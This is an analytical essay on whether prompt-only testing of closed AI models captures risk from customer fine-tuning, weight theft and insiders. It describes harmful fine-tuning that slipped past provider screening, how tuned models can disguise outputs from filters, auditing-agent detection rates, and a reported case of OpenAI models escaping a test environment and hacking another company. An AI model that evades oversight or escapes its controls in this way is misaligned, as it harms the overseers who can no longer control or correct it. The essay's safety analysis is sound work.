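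Anthropic once committed to reassessing its trained models on a fixed schedule, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At first, the schedule required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced a fixed sixfold buffer, which was not measured in task length, with informal estimates of how later research would affect the model. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

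Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets no interval for retesting a particular model. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and sets out the evidence about their capabilities. Each report is a chance to reassess older models, but it could rely on tests done before their release. The policy requires an extra analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that one it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. Discovering a better way to use an existing model does not by itself trigger this requirement.

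Anthropic checks its safeguards more continuously. The policy describes red-teaming, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and threat intelligence as ways to keep assessing jailbreaks. These methods may reveal new ways past a filter, but they aren't designed to measure whether the model behind the filter can now complete longer attacks.

### Retesting, patching and withdrawal

A defender of API-level testing can accept all these measurements and still argue that a closed model is manageable. As soon as new prompts and agent software become public, testers can try them on the same model that attackers use. If a retest finds a dangerous ability, the developer can tighten the filters, limit each account's usage, or take the model off sale. The US export restrictions of June 2026 showed that a model can become unavailable to many customers after release.

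Davidson and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2023, suggesting that a developer might need a smaller safety buffer if it monitored what customers send and receive, noticed risky improvements and restricted access in response. On this view, premise 5 doesn't have to be true in advance, because the developer can correct the problem when the test result goes out of date.

The reply is strong when retesting happens. UK AISI's testing schedule allows for it, and the institute now tests models at several budgets. But new releases compete for testers' time, and older models can stay in use for a long time. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is Fable 5.1's fallback for hacking-related requests. If somebody finds a much better way to use Opus 4.8, the test results from its release will no longer show how safe that fallback is.

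Retesting also comes too late if attackers find a method first and keep it to themselves. Suppose a developer retests every six months and each round takes a month. If attackers' discoveries come at random times, they will have a new method for four months on average, and seven at most, before the next round ends. Even then, the testers may not think of the same method. Monitoring could shorten the delay, but only if the attackers' traffic looks suspicious.

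Four months is a long time in cybersecurity, where an agent can complete an attack within hours. Withdrawing the model afterwards won't recover stolen data or erase instructions a customer has already saved. The developer may also hesitate to withdraw a model that many businesses depend on, especially if the evidence is a single new result.

The defender's reply depends most of all on the developer having the only copies of the model. Anyone else who has a copy, such as a thief, can apply every later improvement in elicitation to it, and the developer cannot patch or withdraw that copy.

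## Fine-tuning services open to customers

Some developers and cloud companies sell fine-tuning, which lets a customer change a closed model's weights without holding a copy of them. This contradicts premise 2, that outsiders reach a closed model only by prompting it. The developer can still withdraw a model tuned this way.

Let F be the most that a customer with access to fine-tuning can get out of a model. This customer can also prompt, and somebody with the weights could do the same training at home, so:

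C ≤ F ≤ W

Testers who only prompt the standard model can't find capabilities that prompting doesn't elicit. If fine-tuning can elicit much more than prompting, attackers who use the fine-tuning service can exceed the test result, however well the testers searched.

### How the services work

The usual process has five steps:

1. The customer uploads a file of example prompts, each with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.
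2. The provider screens the file. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers run classifiers over the examples and reject files with too much harmful content.
3. The provider trains a private version of the model on its own servers. Google does this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones.
4. The provider may test the tuned version before the customer can use it.
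5. The customer sends prompts to the tuned version much as it would to the standard one. The weights stay with the provider. Microsoft, for example, gives the customer exclusive use of a tuned model on one of its services but no way to download it.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule. The model generates many answers, the rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes how customers can score answers by comparing text, using another model, or running their own code. The customer doesn't have to write example answers, so a filter that checks the training file for harmful answers may have little to check. The provider would also need to examine the scoring rule.

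### Which closed models customers can tune

The table shows what four large sellers' documents listed in 2026, leaving out models that have since shut down.

| Seller | Closed models | Who can tune them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | o4-mini | Customers generally |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Invited customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Current customers |
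| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Customers generally |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Claude 3 Haiku, Amazon's own Nova models | Customers generally |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI's notice gives no safety reason, so the closure is weak evidence that the company considers fine-tuning dangerous.

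Microsoft still sells fine-tuning for some of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). In May it made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, though only by invitation.

Google, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning to newer models. In April 2026, a customer noted in a post on Google's developer forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, that no Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. By the summer, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example, and Google Cloud also offered training with the customer's own scoring rules on 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning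 for Gemini models*.

Customers' options for fine-tuning Claude have changed very little since 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024.

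GPT-6 Astra, Fable and Mythos don't appear on any of these lists, so premise 2 seems to hold for them with respect to fine-tuning by ordinary customers. The premise fails for Gemini 3.5 Flash and, among invited customers, for GPT-5.

### Weaker refusals

Customers who fine-tune a model can undo its refusal training and improve its skill in a narrow field. Tests of the standard product miss both effects. Testing a helpful-only version, which has no refusals to remove, solves the first problem but still misses any skill added by the customer's training.

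In 2023, researchers undid GPT-3.5's refusals with ten training examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight harmful fine-tuning methods from earlier research through OpenAI's service on GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All eight got past the existing checks, and the tuned models gave harmful answers about subjects such as violence and cybercrime.

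No single example in the training files looked harmful, so a filter that checked them one at a time found nothing to block. Several of the tuned models also appeared fairly safe on a standard set of 330 harmful requests. They gave harmful answers only when the researchers asked in the way the attack required. Testers using an ordinary refusal test would therefore have missed the problem, even on the tuned models.

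The newest model in that experiment dates from April 2025, and later models may be harder to corrupt. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were harmful, which is a less demanding test than whether they would help somebody carry out an attack.

Customers can also weaken a model's safety by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-4o mini produced threats and sexual insults after training on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The standard model had not done this. The tuned model still refused many harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed some of the change. Models tuned in similar ways also differed in how harmful their answers were, so a test of one tuned version is an unreliable guide to another.

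Results from open-weight models suggest that the effect of fine-tuning on safety depends heavily on the customer's aim. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), 72–79% of attacks succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B after standard fine-tuning on harmful data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined Llama and Qwen models that other people had tuned and published for many different purposes, and found no uniform collapse in safety. The tuned Qwen models got worse at avoiding needless refusals, by an average of about 20 percentage points. An attacker who tunes a model specifically to remove refusals can expect much more consistent results.

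### Added skill

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on expert demonstrations produced a state-of-the-art score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. Someone who tested only the standard GPT-4o would have underestimated what a customer with good training data could do with it.

Fine-tuning that improves a model at its target tasks often makes it worse at others. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that this happened when Thomson Reuters tuned commercial models for its own work. The published models in *Safety Direction Adapter* lost an average of more than 9 percentage points on general ability. A cyberattack with many steps needs a range of skills, so a model trained heavily on one step could become worse at the whole attack. But an attacker could use the tuned model for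 that step and another model for the rest.

Good examples are also hard to get, because only somebody who already knows how to make a pathogen can write expert demonstrations of it, and that person needs the model less. Reinforcement fine-tuning partly removes this obstacle because the customer only has to recognise a good answer. Answers are easier to check in hacking than in biology, so the gap between C and F is probably larger for hacking. However, none of these results measures a dangerous skill in a tuned closed model.

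### What screening catches

Microsoft publishes the clearest account of safety checks before and after fine-tuning. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, describes how the company screens the training data and then holds simulated conversations with the tuned model. Both checks look for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories, including advice on illegal acts, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. Google Cloud's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning describes no safety check, though the company may have checks that it doesn't describe there. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues wrote that Google let customers tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the training data.

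These checks look for harmful content but don't measure whether training has made the model better at finding software flaws or planning laboratory work. A large gain in a dangerous skill could therefore pass unnoticed if the examples and test answers looked harmless. When a job fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories were the problem, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the job. This is fair to honest customers, but it also helps an attacker adjust the data and try again.

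Egler and colleagues tried a more thorough check, giving an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 the training data and the model before and after tuning, and having it rate the risk from 0 to 10. They ran the agent 20 times on each of the eight harmful models and on five models tuned for legitimate purposes. The table shows how often the agent flagged the harmful models, with the threshold set to allow a false-alarm rate of 0% or 1%.

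| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

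The agent did much better when it could read the data, guess what the attacker was planning and test for that. But the 56.2% detection rate depends on allowing one false alarm. Only 100 audits were of legitimate models, so one false alarm is a 1% rate, and setting the threshold to avoid it cuts detection to 6.2%. The version in the row above catches slightly less, but its detection rate barely depends on the threshold.

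Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, 20 of them malicious. An agent with the 56.2% detection rate would catch about 11, miss 9 and raise about 100 false alarms. Staff could review the roughly 111 flagged jobs by hand. The 9 missed jobs are a bigger problem than the false alarms if even one of those 9 could lead to serious harm.

Providers can also change the training itself. *RefusalGuard* proposes a defence that kept attack success low on open models where standard fine-tuning had raised it above 70%. Somebody with the weights could leave such a defence out, but a customer can't, because the provider runs the training. The evidence so far comes from small open models, and attackers will look for ways around any defence that a large provider adopts.

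### Filters on the tuned version

Even if a malicious fine-tuning job gets through, the provider can still filter the customer's inputs to the tuned model and its outputs. Egler and colleagues didn't include this filtering in their experiment, so their results don't show how much harmful output a customer would have received from a well-filtered service.

Filters could preserve much of the equivalence claim, because a filter can block requests for exploits whether or not the model would have refused them, and however skilled the model has become. But a tuned model can learn to disguise harmful answers, as some in the experiment did, and a filter that reads ordinary text may miss them. A probe like Fable's may also become less accurate after training has changed the model's internal activity. Testing the same filters on the standard model would not reveal either problem, so testers would have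 to attack tuned versions with the filters on.

On present evidence, screening alone does not ensure that API-level testing measures the risk that matters when customers can fine-tune a model. Bowen and colleagues recommend that developers have highly reliable safeguards before they offer fine-tuning on a model with dangerous abilities. The eight models that passed OpenAI's checks did not meet that standard, at least without filters.

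### Closing the gap

Defenders of API-level testing can reply that developers could close this gap without giving testers the weights. The simplest way is to let testers use the same fine-tuning service as customers. The lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose, AL1, doesn't include fine-tuning, so a paying customer can currently fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash while a tester at that level can't.

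Giving testers access to fine-tuning that every customer can buy adds little risk, so the usual worries about deeper access are weaker here. The cost also looks modest. Microsoft pauses each reinforcement fine-tuning job when its training costs reach $5,000, though the customer can choose to continue. Ten jobs stopped at that point would cost $50,000.

Testers can't try every training file a customer might upload. They can tune a few versions to bring out hacking or biology skills, and repeat the training to see how much the results vary. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered supposedly removed knowledge within a few training steps, so testers could probably find much of what is already in the weights. They would be less able to anticipate an attacker with better data, such as a state with a large private collection of exploits.

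A developer can also refuse to offer fine-tuning on its strongest models, which removes this route for those models. Closing an existing service takes longer. OpenAI customers can keep using the versions they have already tuned until the company retires the underlying model, so a harmful version that passed the checks could stay in use after January 2027. A developer would also have to end fine-tuning at every cloud company that sells its model.

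Withdrawal makes less difference if attackers can get similar results by tuning an open-weight model. Thomson Reuters has already moved to an open-weight model for its own training, according to Lorica, and attackers could do the same. A closed model's fine-tuning service adds to the danger only if the tuned closed model would be better than the tuned open one. This keeps h₂, the harm added by customer fine-tuning, fairly low while sellers offer only older or smaller models. It would rise if they offered fine-tuning for a model like Mythos. The developer would then need to test tuned versions before customers could use the service.

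## Theft and leaks of model weights

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer, unlike a customer of a fine-tuning service. Premise 2, that outside users reach the model only by prompting it, assumes that nobody steals the weights. A thief could get up to W, the most that anyone with the weights could get out of the model, and the result of an API-level test can be well below W.

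### What a thief gains and still needs

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account rules, which stay on the developer's servers. The thief can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, which worked on practically every open-weight model in the TamperBench study. The developer can't screen the thief's training data, limit the number of attempts or recall the stolen copy.

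Someone who steals a model's weights still has to supply much of what an API customer gets from the provider. A leading model is too large for an ordinary computer, so the thief needs servers with specialised chips (GPUs), software that splits the model across them, and people who can keep them running. A hacking agent may use tens of millions of tokens on one task, so a thief with a few servers might manage fewer such runs than a paying customer.

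In the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs and economies of scale. But a group that wants the model only for its own attacks needs far less hardware than a company with millions of users.

Stolen weights also reveal little about how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats that knowledge as a separate target, spread across source code, documents and people's heads. Banerjee agrees that the weights show little beyond a model's architecture, but adds that anyone able to steal them has probably taken many of the company's methods too.

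Model weights are large files, so a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, as Anthropic does. If the weights took up 1 terabyte, a thief could copy them in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second. At 100 kilobytes per second, it would take about 116 days, which gives the developer many more chances to notice.

### RAND's five security levels

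The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation. The report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out what a developer would need to do to stop different kinds of thieves. It identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists some of these attacks, including bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an agent hired, corrupting code from a supplier, and breaking in with weapons.

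The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

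SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority a state gives to stealing the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for detailed requirements, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Even at SL5, the claim is only that the defences "could plausibly thwart" them. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy, it quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

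To estimate p₃, the chance that the theft route opens, somebody has to judge both a company's defences and attackers' interest in its models. A security level describes only the defences. A company at SL3 might be fairly safe if no state is interested in its models, and almost certain to lose them if several states are. Prompting the model provides no information about the defences or the attackers' interest.

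### Whom Anthropic's security excludes

Companies rarely say which level they have reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only give a personal estimate of where the laboratories stand, because the information isn't public. Anthropic has at least said which attackers it is trying to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the scope of its current protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

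| Attackers | In scope for ASL-3 security |
| --- | --- |
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No |

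This looks closest to RAND's SL3, except that it leaves out the insiders with the most access.

The scope had barely changed by August 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post reviewing the report from a security specialist's perspective, says that sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of unknown software flaws remain out of scope. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and letting only approved programs run. It redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are.

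Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent, because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies and its models are improving faster than its defences. It also says that stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make theft more attractive by closing off easier ways to get at a model's abilities. If that's right, protecting the API better raises both the chance of theft and theft's share of the remaining risk.

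Version 2.2 justified excluding states by saying that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The choice of security therefore depended on a capability test. If that test had missed an ability because the testers could only prompt the model, Anthropic might have protected the weights against the wrong attackers.

That reason has become harder to defend since Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The current policy uses that term for programmes with millions of dollars and some recently trained scientists. Such programmes may be much weaker than a state's hackers, but a model that helps them could plausibly help a state too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's continued reliance on ASL-3 and worries especially about "Model 2", an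 unreleased model that the August report disclosed.

### Recorded leaks and thefts

Two well-known leaks came from outsiders whom the developers had allowed to use the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

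Neither model was nearly as capable as today's closed models, and Meta had shared LLaMA more widely than a closed-weight developer would. The leaks are still relevant because closed models also run on partners' servers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how a model would meet the security standard in a partner's environment.

Several incidents in 2026 are easy to confuse with theft of weights:

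- In March, documents about Anthropic's Mythos leaked before its release. Curry (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*, reports that they warned of cyber risks.
- In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights.
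- In July, OpenAI said its own AI systems had escaped a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. A break-in at an AI company is not in itself evidence that anyone copied a model.

The contractors got unauthorised access to a strong model, but Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. It couldn't have done that if they had copied the weights.

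The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare. A state that steals a model has reason to keep quiet, and the company may not notice the theft or may not want to disclose it. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip, after the key had worked for several weeks. Model weights are better protected than a contractor's platform, but the case shows that a developer can miss a breach for weeks.

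Better disclosure rules would help. Anthropic's policy proposal *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) lists unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident in its own right.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can estimate how dangerous a stolen model could be by modifying its own model as a thief might. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was about to release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. The tests were meant to estimate the risk from people who download the model, but someone who stole a closed model could use the same methods.

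The researchers assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's own training system. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

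| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Biology questions and laboratory protocols, with a web browser | 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal and a web browser |
| Closed model for comparison | Helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 | Public version of o3, which refused 0.7% of the time |
| Open models for comparison | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | None |
| Effect of the training | Substantial gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
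| Result against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others | No better on any test |

On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on those questions, but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The non-profit SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

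The hacking results were much weaker. No model got through any of five simulated networks without hints. Supervised training on successful solutions and choosing among several possible actions added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They noted that an attacker might accept that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

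OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests before the release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability. OpenAI thinks a model at that level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

The study partly supports black-box testing. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a better browsing tool, and in cybersecurity the extra training helped very little. For gpt-oss, testers who could only prompt a helpful-only version with a good browser would probably have found most of the capability a thief could get from the weights. With only the released version, they would have recorded a zero on the threat questions.

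This may not be true of other models. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain. They also say they may have underestimated the worst case, because their dataset was fairly small and contained no real undiscovered software flaws, and their agent software was simple. A state might have better data and agent software. It might also continue the model's basic training on biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, although a comparison with o4-mini suggested that the filtering had made little difference.

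The comparisons would also be harder to repeat for a leading closed model. OpenAI could be reassured that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better overall than o3, because it had already judged o3 to be below the High level. If Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos in the same way, it might have no stronger model that it already knew to be safe enough, so it would have to judge directly whether the result was dangerous. It would also have to guard the fine-tuned version very carefully, because that would be the most useful version to steal.

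TamperBench attacked many more models in 2026, but it did not train them to be as good as possible at hacking or biology. The most useful evidence on the equivalence claim would be a study like OpenAI's on a closed model, comparing the public API, a helpful-only version and a maliciously fine-tuned version on the same tasks.

### How Anthropic's policy connects theft to testing

Anthropic once had a rule that contradicted premise 2. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" and therefore to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has no such rule.

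| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version of the model to test | One without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training | Not specified |
| Minimum elicitation | Basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less | Not specified |
| Allowance for theft after the test | Extra headroom in case someone steals the model within months and improves it | Not specified |
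| Main role of theft in the policy | Assumption for tests, and a reason for security standards | A risk that developers should argue they have contained |

Even the older rule covered only what a thief could do with techniques available to a "moderately resourced group". It excluded techniques that need confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic also admitted that the headroom was very hard to estimate.

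Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy discusses theft mainly in its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers take precautions against opportunistic theft once a model can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons, and about the same for one that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own. For the weapons thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

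Anthropic still runs tests relevant to theft despite the change in the policy. The system card for Mythos 5.1 includes results with the filters off and one from a helpful-only variant. But Anthropic could now drop those tests without breaking a rule about which version of the model to test, so outside readers have to check each report to see whether its results show what a thief could do with the model.

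### Whether theft is too unlikely to matter

Defenders of API-level testing can reply that they needn't worry about W if nobody is likely to steal the weights. Anthropic made a limited form of this argument in May 2025, when it removed more kinds of insiders from the scope of ASL-3. According to the policy's changelog, the weapons risk in question involves large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, was more likely than theft to lead to such access. It added that only a small number of employees might be capable of stealing the model.

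For that threat, it makes sense to spend most of the effort on testing the API's safeguards. But even if few people could steal the weights, many could end up using them. A single employee could post the weights online, and the LLaMA leak showed that anyone can then get them. In the earlier invented example that summed harm over routes, a 1% chance of theft was enough to match all the harm from API misuse.

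The chance of theft also grows with the number of places that hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance per year of losing them, independently of the others. With one site, the yearly chance of theft is 0.5%. With ten, it is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

These figures are invented, and real sites share software and staff, so their risks aren't independent. But the calculation shows why Anthropic worries about adding new computing providers.

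AI may make theft easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) says that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. It describes a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several people seeking money, and a state espionage operator, all of whom kept up attacks on multiple victims. These cases don't show that a lone hacker could steal a leading model. Banerjee thinks such a theft is very unlikely and would worry more about states in any case. But an estimate of p₃ from 2024 is probably too low for 2026 unless companies' defences have improved as fast as attackers' abilities.

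### States that already have experts

Another reply is that a state might steal a model, but that this probably wouldn't do much harm because states already employ skilled hackers and biologists. Version 2.2 excludes state attackers for this reason. The argument is strongest for tasks that a few experts can do, since a state weapons programme doesn't need a chatbot to explain known methods to its scientists.

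The reply is weaker when a state is short of labour, because a stolen model lets it do more work even if the model is no better than its experts. A state with 500 expert hackers could use the model to run thousands of attacks at once, without the developer seeing any of them. It could also use the model for mass surveillance, one of the misuses Banerjee lists.

Banerjee thinks the most valuable target may be a model that the public can't use yet. In his hypothetical example, an unreleased model makes AI research five times as fast, and a country that is behind could steal it to catch up much more quickly. API-level tests of released products would miss this danger. A model with no outside customers causes no harm through ordinary API use, but its weights already exist and someone can steal them.

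Banerjee suggests that the state could also sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, although he doubts that they would often be worth so much. He assumes that only countries competing to build advanced AI would buy them. Even then, a sale would give the model to another government whose plans the developer didn't consider.

It seems less likely that a state would publish the weights deliberately. Banerjee points out that revealing the theft would harm the state's diplomatic relations, and that a developer could recognise its own model. The developer could, for instance, train the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Hacktivists, however, might publish the weights on principle and wouldn't try to hide what they had done.

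Accidental leaks are harder to rule out, because a state that steals a model has to protect its copy from insiders and other hackers, just as the developer did. As a made-up example, if there is a 2% chance that a state steals a model and a 10% chance that the copy then leaks to the public, the chance of a public leak by this path is 0.2%. Such a leak would make the model available to more people, including some who lack experts of their own. The argument that states gain little from stealing a model therefore doesn't cover all the harm that could follow.

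### Nearly equal open models

Banerjee also argues that a stolen model is worth little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A thief would take large risks to get a model when anyone could soon download a similar one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports that researchers think China's open-weight models are narrowing its gap with the United States. A narrower gap should reduce both the incentive to steal a model and the harm that a theft adds.

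A closed model can be worth stealing even if open models will soon match it, especially for hacking. If it can find software flaws that no open model can, a thief could use it to break into many networks before defenders get comparable tools, and would still have the stolen data after open models caught up. A two-month lead is probably worth less for biological weapons, because an attacker may need months of laboratory work.

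The argument also applies to the API. If an open model can already do what the closed model does, an attacker who can't get past the closed model's filters can download the open one. The closed model then adds little harm, whether through theft or ordinary API use. API-level testing would still miss most of the risk that matters, because most of it would come from the open model.

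## Insiders and models used inside the company

A model can also cause harm without leaving the developer's servers or receiving a request from a customer. Premise 1, that the harm of concern comes from outside users, leaves out three kinds of actor: an employee or contractor who misuses access to a model, an outsider who takes over an insider's account, and a model that causes harm while it works inside the company. None of them has to go through the customer API, so its filters, bans and usage caps don't restrain them. The developer would have to build similar protections for its own systems.

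In the earlier sum of expected harm over five routes, p₄ is the chance that the inside-access route opens. For every model that a company uses itself, p₄ reaches 1 before release, when staff start working with the model. Only h₄, the harm that follows, is uncertain.

### What insiders can use

Insiders can use models that customers can't. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was the unreleased Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Staff who test for dangerous abilities also need helpful-only versions of models and a way to turn the filters off. AI agents used inside the company may have login credentials, access to source code, and far more tokens per task than most customers would pay for.

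For an employee with access to a helpful-only version of the model, capability tests run with safeguards off give a realistic picture of what prompting can achieve. If the employee can also fine-tune the model, the limit is W, the same as for a thief.

Companies disclose little about which insiders have access to their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes screening of employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and regular reviews of who may use unreleased models. For the weights themselves, it lists approval by several people and detailed logging. It is vaguer about people who use an unreleased model through an interface, for whom OpenAI "may" monitor and log the granting of access. The framework doesn't give the number of people with access, although the risk depends on it. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of seriously misusing a model,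 independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one case is about 1% with 100 people and about 9.5% with 1,000.

Logs are less useful against an outsider who has taken over an account, because the requests appear under an employee's name. Somebody has to notice odd activity on the account or tip the company off, as happened with the contractors who used Mythos Preview.

Models are insiders too, and they do a growing share of the work. Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes two kinds of protection for internal use. Automated monitors review the models' actions afterwards, while sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes can block an action before it takes effect. But as Mowshowitz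 points out, the report also discloses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

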